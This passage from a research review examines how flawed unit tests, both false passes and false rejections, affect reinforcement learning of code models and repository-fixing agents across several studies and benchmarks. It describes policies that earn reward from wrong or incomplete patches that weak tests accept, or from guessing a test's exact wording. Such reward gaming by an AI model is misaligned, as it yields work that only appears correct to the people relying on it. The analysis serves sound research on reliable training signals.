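Training with TACO's tests made single attempts slightly less successful than no training. But the 2.5-point difference between the two trained models is fewer than three of the 105 problems, and the paper gives only one result for each set of tests. The gap for ten attempts is more convincing because it is eight problems.

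*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tests in CodeContests, a collection of problems whose builders had made tests by randomly altering existing inputs. One agent writes a program that generates new inputs, and another writes a program that checks whether they obey the problem's rules. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning examples, then used the GRPO variant DAPO to train it on the same problems with either the old or the new tests. Training with the new tests instead of the old ones raised the pass rate on LiveCodeBench from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

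The largest comparison of test sets comes from Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. Their system, RobustTests, first collects programs that pass some tests and fail others, then has a model write tests that expose the errors. It keeps a varied selection, so that the tests do not all catch the same mistakes. The team trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems, with around 40 tests per problem from each of five methods:

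| Source of the tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| Model writes tests directly | 65.75% |
| HardTests method | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21% |
| RobustTests, all-or-nothing reward | 67.84% |
| RobustTests, partial credit | 68.39% |

The paper reports a gain of about 3 points, but part of this comes from giving partial credit to programs that pass only some tests. When both use an all-or-nothing reward, RobustTests beats CodeContests+ by 2.4 points. HardTests and CodeContests+ did no better than tests that a model wrote directly, though the team reimplemented the HardTests method and limited the number of tests.

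Two related projects are less useful for this comparison. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) accepts a generated test only if two known correct solutions agree on its output. It reports steadier training and better results, mainly on medium and hard problems. *CodeContests-O* (2026) repeatedly revises its tests after running them on correct and wrong solutions. The final tests accept 89% of correct solutions and reject 90% of wrong ones. It reports a 9.52% improvement for Qwen2.5-7B on LiveCodeBench, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of better tests from that of additional training.

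### Why the results differ

The new contest tests reduced false rejections as well as false passes. TACO's tests rejected 21% of the correct programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and HardTests rejected 8%. The drop was even larger for CodeContests. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked its old tests against contestants' submissions to 10,166 problems, and on more than 4,000 of them the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Many test inputs broke the problem's rules, and the collection could not accept more than one right answer. A problem whose tests reject nearly everything gives almost every attempt the same reward, so DAPO skips most of that problem's groups. The new tests may have helped mainly by making such problems usable.

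Unlike in the contest studies, the stronger tests in the MBPP experiment added false rejections. The contest studies may therefore overstate the harm from false passes, and the MBPP experiment may understate it.

RobustTests provides some evidence that false passes matter on their own. A manual inspection found that about 10% of the tests it kept were still invalid, so its gain is less likely to come from a reduction in false rejections. The partial-credit reward added 1.2 points without the program that filters invalid inputs and about 0.6 with it, which suggests that the remaining false rejections still did some harm.

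Errors were also less common in the MBPP experiment, where about 7% of rewarded programs had confirmed bugs, compared with the 39% that He and colleagues found with TACO's tests. In the same study by He and colleagues, 30% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, which small test inputs do not detect. Training on contest problems could therefore reward a simple, slow method on many problems and teach the policy to rely on it, whereas the gaps in MBPP's tests vary more from task to task. This is a guess, because none of the contest studies reports whether weak tests made slow programs more common.

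Tests can also change which problems a model learns from. Gureja and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on programs chosen using model-written tests. More thorough tests raised the average benchmark score by 3 points. But requiring a program to pass more than two tests lowered the score, apparently because this removed many of the harder problems from the training data. In another comparison, a model trained on more hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on more easy problems, with solutions in both training sets required to pass only 60% of their tests.

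Training length does not explain the difference in any simple way, because the gap between TACO and HardTests appeared within 100 steps, a quarter of the length of the MBPP runs. The amount of data per step may matter more. Zhang, Yan and colleagues used a batch size of 256, while the MBPP runs graded 16 programs per step. Zhang, Yan and colleagues also used much larger models, and Chuyifei Zhang's experiment cannot show whether false passes do more harm at that scale.

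Random variation is another possible explanation. Even with five seeds, the MBPP experiment had an uncertainty of about 0.6 to 0.8 points either way. The contest studies give a single figure for each set of tests, and some of these figures differ by only one or two points.

HardTests, by He and colleagues, already contains the tests needed to separate the effects of false passes from those of false rejections. It includes a subset of inputs that a model wrote directly. Of the correct programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this subset accepts 92.3% and the full set accepts 91.7%, so their false-rejection rates are almost equal. However, 58% of the programs that pass the subset are wrong, compared with 21% for the full set. Training one model with the subset and another with the full set would change the false passes while leaving the false rejections nearly the same. The paper reports training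 only with TACO's tests and the full set.

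## Training agents on repositories with corrected tests

Two studies from late 2026 trained coding agents on repository tasks after correcting some of the labels. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent improved when they removed tasks whose tests reject correct patches, but they detected no improvement when they added tests to catch wrong patches. Liu and colleagues' agent improved by several points with stronger tests. These results conflict less than they appear to, largely because Liu and colleagues changed the tests for every training task, while Zhang and colleagues changed them for about a quarter of the tasks.

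### Four versions of the SWE-Gym tasks

Zhang and colleagues built four training sets of 512 tasks each from SWE-Gym:

- The original set keeps the issues and tests as SWE-Gym released them.
- The filtered set is the original set without its 77 never-solved tasks, which the base model failed in all eight attempts. Tasks that the model sometimes solves take their place.
- The audited set contains only tasks that survived the search for overly strict tests.
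- The hardened set is the audited set plus the 493 new tests against false passes.

The original set is a fairly strong baseline. The researchers had already excluded broken tasks, duplicates and vague issues, and they limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set, compared with 54% of the pool it came from. They also matched the audited set to the original in difficulty, so the base model passes 49.8% of attempts on the audited set and 48.3% on the original. The filtered set is easier, with a pass rate of 56.8%.

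They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set for 80 GRPO steps, in three runs with different random seeds. For each run, they chose the checkpoint that did best on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They then evaluated it on 397 other tasks from that benchmark and 638 from a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. Neither benchmark shares a repository with the training tasks.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain (points) |
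|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

### Where the audited set's gain comes from

Training on the audited set instead of the original one raised the score by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. On each benchmark alone, scores from the two training sets overlap, but when the two benchmarks are averaged, every run on the audited set gained more than every run on the original set. If the sets were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

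The gain comes mainly from removing tasks whose tests reject correct patches. The audit removed 156 of the original set's tasks, 142 of which had such tests, and it removed none for having weak tests. False passes remained common in the audited set, making up 29% of a sample of passing patches from two of the training runs. However, the two sets differ in 198 tasks, and nobody measured the false-pass share in the original set, so some other difference between the tasks could have contributed.

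The issue in one removed task asks pandas to deprecate passing JSON text directly to its `read_json` function. It doesn't specify the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four others failed only the wording check. Training on this group with the original labels therefore favoured guessing the sentence over fixing the issue.

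Dropping the tasks that a model never solves does not remove this problem. In the original set, this filter removes 57 tasks with overly strict tests, but they supplied only 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards, which are the only groups a policy learns from. It keeps another 85 tasks with such tests, which were sometimes solved and supplied 19.5% of those groups. The filtered set's average gain was 0.9 points, or 2.3 without one poor run, compared with 3.9 for the audited set.

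The damage appeared only after step 40. Until then, agents trained on the original and audited sets had similar scores on the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints. The original set's average fell from a peak of 52.5% at step 30 to 48.0% at step 80, while the audited set's ended at 53.0%.

In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, while false passes caused the lasting harm. But those models could learn one way around the rejection rule and use it on every sum. Repository tasks have unstated requirements that differ between tasks, so a policy that learns the exact wording of a warning required by one task probably gains nothing on the next.

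### Adding tests against false passes

The hardened and audited sets contain the same tasks in the same order and differ only in the added tests, so comparing them isolates the effect of false passes. The added tests lowered the average score by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and raised it by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro.

The gain on SWE-bench Pro comes from a single run. The three pairs of runs with matching seeds differ by −1.8, +0.1 and +5.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, and by between −0.8 and +1.0 points on SWE-bench Verified. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from these pairs extend about 2.3 points either side of the mean on SWE-bench Verified and nearly nine on SWE-bench Pro. The experiment therefore found no effect, but it can't rule out a gain of two points.

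On the 143 tasks that received new tests, the training reward was about 13 points lower for the hardened set than for the audited set. That could mean that the policy became worse, or only that the grading became stricter. To find out, Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on passing patches from two runs that had trained on the audited set without those tests, to see what reward the runs would have received under the stricter grading. For example, if a policy passes the old tests on 70% of its attempts and the new tests reject 19% of those passing patches, its reward falls to about 57%.

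Re-grading lowered the reward by 13.2 points in one run and 14.5 in the other, about as much as the observed drop, so almost all of the drop came from stricter grading. The policies trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policies trained without them would have. The estimate assumes that the re-graded patches are typical of all passing patches in those runs.

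So the policy hardly learned to avoid the mistakes that the new tests catch, even on its training tasks. One likely reason is that each task came up only two or three times. For the pandas `to_dict` task, the new tests reject all five known wrong patches, including the one that ignores `into=`, but the policy had little opportunity to learn about optional arguments from seeing one task a few times.

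The repair was also limited. The new tests cover 143 of the 512 tasks and catch about a quarter of the false passes in later training. Those caught make up only about 7% of the sampled passing patches, partly because the rule for keeping a test was strict. In a task from pydantic, a library for checking data, five of seven distinct passing patches were false passes, and each of the five supplied a candidate test. The researchers discarded four of these tests because the tests also rejected patches whose status was in doubt. The remaining test catches one of the five false passes.

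*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* likewise found that, for short programs, weak tests inflated the training reward without a matching difference in performance on new tasks.

### Strengthening the tests of every task

Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, whose original tests had accepted a deliberately wrong patch. One run used the original tests and the other used the strengthened ones, with all other settings the same. They evaluated both models on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each.

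The run with strengthened tests reached 59.1% at step 200. The run with the original tests never scored above 55.5% through step 350 and was behind at every step where the researchers compared the two.

The training statistics, by contrast, favored the run with the original tests, which had mastered 40.9% of its tasks by step 250, compared with 29.0% for the run with strengthened tests. In these runs, a task counts as mastered once all eight attempts in a group pass, and it is then removed from training.

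Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between 40.9% and 29.0% as an estimate of how much of the mastery was spurious. They are more cautious in their appendix, because the two policies learned from different rewards and the gap therefore reflects both stricter grading and different learning. Re-grading the first run's patches with the strengthened tests, as Zhang and colleagues did, would separate these two effects.

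Removing mastered tasks may have added to the effect. If weak tests accept eight incomplete fixes for the same issue, the run with the original tests drops the task before the policy has solved it, while the run with strengthened tests keeps it. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because in another run with the same model, the policy's average reward on tasks it had mastered was still about 0.95 at step 350. It fell to about 0.85 by step 500, after the period compared here.

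Each set of tests was used in only one training run. According to Liu and colleagues, differences below about two points are within the spread between runs of the same recipe. That figure comes from averages over several checkpoints, and single checkpoints can vary more. In another of their runs, scores alternated between 60.1–62.0% and 56.5–59.4% across checkpoints from step 220 to step 380. Much of a 3.6-point lead at one checkpoint could therefore be luck. The lead's consistency across checkpoints makes pure luck less likely, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

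In a later run, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 4,889 strengthened tasks and 7,500 others, and it reached 65.7%, compared with 63.8% without the strengthened tasks. This comparison doesn't show whether the strengthened tasks caused the gain, because the researchers also changed two other training settings.

### Filtering out low-quality tasks

A developer can also remove faulty tasks without repairing any tests. Liu and colleagues compared 7,500 tasks their full audit had accepted with 7,500 that had passed only the usual admission check. The audit had rejected most of the tasks in the second set, about half of them for loose tests and about 30% for overly strict ones. Training on the accepted tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Verified at all five steps compared, again with one run per set.

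In this comparison, the better set also had the higher mastery rate by step 250, at 35.3% against 23.8%. A policy can master a task with overly loose tests without solving it, but may never master a task with overly strict tests. A higher mastery rate can therefore indicate better or worse labels, depending on which error is more common.

*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar filter. An agent explores each task's repository and tests, then judges whether the issue is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. When the agent had the gold patch as a reference, its judgments of whether the tests matched the issue agreed fairly well with human annotations, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81%. An internal Qwen-Turbo model trained with reinforcement learning on the approved tasks improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but stayed about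 the same on SWE-bench Verified. The paper plots these results as learning curves and doesn't give the size of the gains or the number of training runs.

The filter removes both kinds of error, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to fewer false passes. It also removes many tasks that the model never solves, because those tasks are more often low-quality. The filtered SWE-Gym set suggests that removing unsolved tasks would not help much by itself.

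In another experiment, *The Verification Horizon* filtered trajectories instead of tasks. Each trajectory was an attempt to build a whole repository from a written specification, and an agent scored the result. Fine-tuning on 9,139 high-scoring trajectories gave a final benchmark score of 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number chosen at random. Fine-tuning on all 19,050 trajectories, without filtering, gave a higher score of 24.75.

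| Comparison | Model | Tasks changed | Error corrected | Seeds | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, audited against original | Qwen3.5-9B | 198 of 512 replaced | mainly false rejections | 3 | +2.4 (Verified), +2.7 (Pro) |
| Zhang and colleagues, filtered against original | Qwen3.5-9B | 77 of 512 replaced | none directly | 3 | +1.1 (Verified), −2.1 (Pro) |
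| Zhang and colleagues, hardened against audited | Qwen3.5-9B | tests added to 143 of 512 | false passes | 3 | −0.1 (Verified), +1.1 (Pro) |
| Liu and colleagues, strengthened against original tests | Qwen3.5-4B | tests changed on all 4,889 | false passes | 1 | at least +3.6 (Verified, step 200) |
| Liu and colleagues, accepted against mostly rejected tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | most of 7,500 replaced | both | 1 | ahead at all five steps (Verified) |
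| *The Verification Horizon*, filtered against unfiltered | Qwen-Turbo | low-quality tasks removed | both | not stated | better on Multilingual and Pro, level on Verified |

### Reconciling the two results on false passes

The difference in coverage could account for most of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks they had selected for their loose tests, and changed the tests on all of them. In the hardened SWE-Gym set, 28% of the tasks had new tests. If the gain is proportional to the share of tasks with corrected tests, Liu and colleagues' gain of 3.6 points would shrink to about one point at that coverage. The new SWE-Gym tests also catch only about half of the later false passes on the tasks they cover, which would reduce the expected gain further. The SWE-Gym experiment could not have detected a gain that small.

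By the same reasoning, strengthening the tests in a full collection should help less than it did in the larger result, which came from a set made up entirely of tasks with loose tests. About 30% of the tasks that Liu and colleagues audited had loose tests.

The two repairs also target different mistakes. The tests added to SWE-Gym catch only broken features. About 78% of the tests that Liu and colleagues added fail on the old code, so these tests check behaviour that the fix is supposed to introduce and can reject incomplete fixes. This difference may affect the benchmark score. A policy rewarded for incomplete fixes can learn to stop too early on any issue, and a benchmark's fail-to-pass tests will sometimes catch that. Breaking a feature, such as by ignoring `into=`, lowers the score only if the benchmark happens to test a similar feature. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of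 test in training.

Training length is a weaker explanation. By step 200, Liu and colleagues' policy had trained on 25,600 attempts, all from groups with mixed rewards. A full SWE-Gym run had only 10,240 attempts, and about a third of the audited set's groups gave the policy nothing to learn from. The late decline on the original SWE-Gym tasks shows that label errors can take dozens of steps to cause visible damage. But training with the strengthened tests gave better results at every step compared, which doesn't suggest that the harm appears only late in training.

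Model strength may also have contributed. The four-billion-parameter model solves fewer tasks than the nine-billion-parameter one, so a larger share of its passing patches is probably wrong, and better tests would remove more false rewards from its training.

Chance remains a plausible explanation for the larger result. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training with tests against false passes raised the SWE-bench Pro score by 5.1 points with the third seed but lowered it by 1.8 with the first. Scores vary less on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, but the three runs on the original SWE-Gym set still differ by up to 4.2 points there, more than the gap of 3.6.

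### What benchmark scores cannot show

Both studies graded their final policies with the benchmarks' original tests, which also accept some wrong patches. Suppose two policies each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but 12 of the first policy's passing patches are wrong and only three of the second's are. Both score 60%, although the first solved 48 tasks and the second 57. Replacing a false pass with a correct patch doesn't raise a policy's score, and attempting the complete fix lowers the score by a point if the patch contains an error that the tests catch.

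Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their held-out results whether the hardened set led to fewer wrong patches that pass. The same limit applies to the gain that Liu and colleagues found. More of the policy's patches passed the benchmark's tests, but that may be because the policy became better at solving issues in general, and it doesn't show that a smaller share of the passing patches was wrong.

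### A more direct comparison

A better experiment would train on the same tasks in the same order in every run, so that weak tests could not remove tasks early. It would use several seeds for each version of the tests. One version would keep the original tests, and the others would add tests for incomplete fixes, tests for broken features, or both. Before training, the researchers would have to check that the new tests do not reject correct patches, since the SWE-Gym results suggest that false rejections are harmful.

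The researchers would then grade the final patches twice, with the benchmark's own tests and with stronger ones. They could use Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests for SWE-bench Verified, excluding the 53 tasks on which the first version of those tests was unfair. The main result would be the share of each policy's passing patches that fail the stronger tests. If training with better tests leads a policy to write more thorough patches, that share should fall even when its score on the benchmark's own tests stays the same. The researchers could also grade both policies' patches on the training tasks with both sets of tests, to separate the effect of stricter grading from a real change in behaviour.

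Comparing two versions would take a moderate amount of compute. If paired runs vary as much as they did on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-Gym study, six pairs would narrow the uncertainty to about one point either way. At 168 to 401 GPU-hours per run, those 12 runs would take roughly 2,000 to 4,800 GPU-hours.

Part of the answer may not require new training. If Zhang and colleagues kept the patches from their SWE-bench Verified evaluations, they could run the stronger tests on those patches and directly compare the false-pass shares of the audited and hardened policies. Liu and colleagues could do the same for their two runs.
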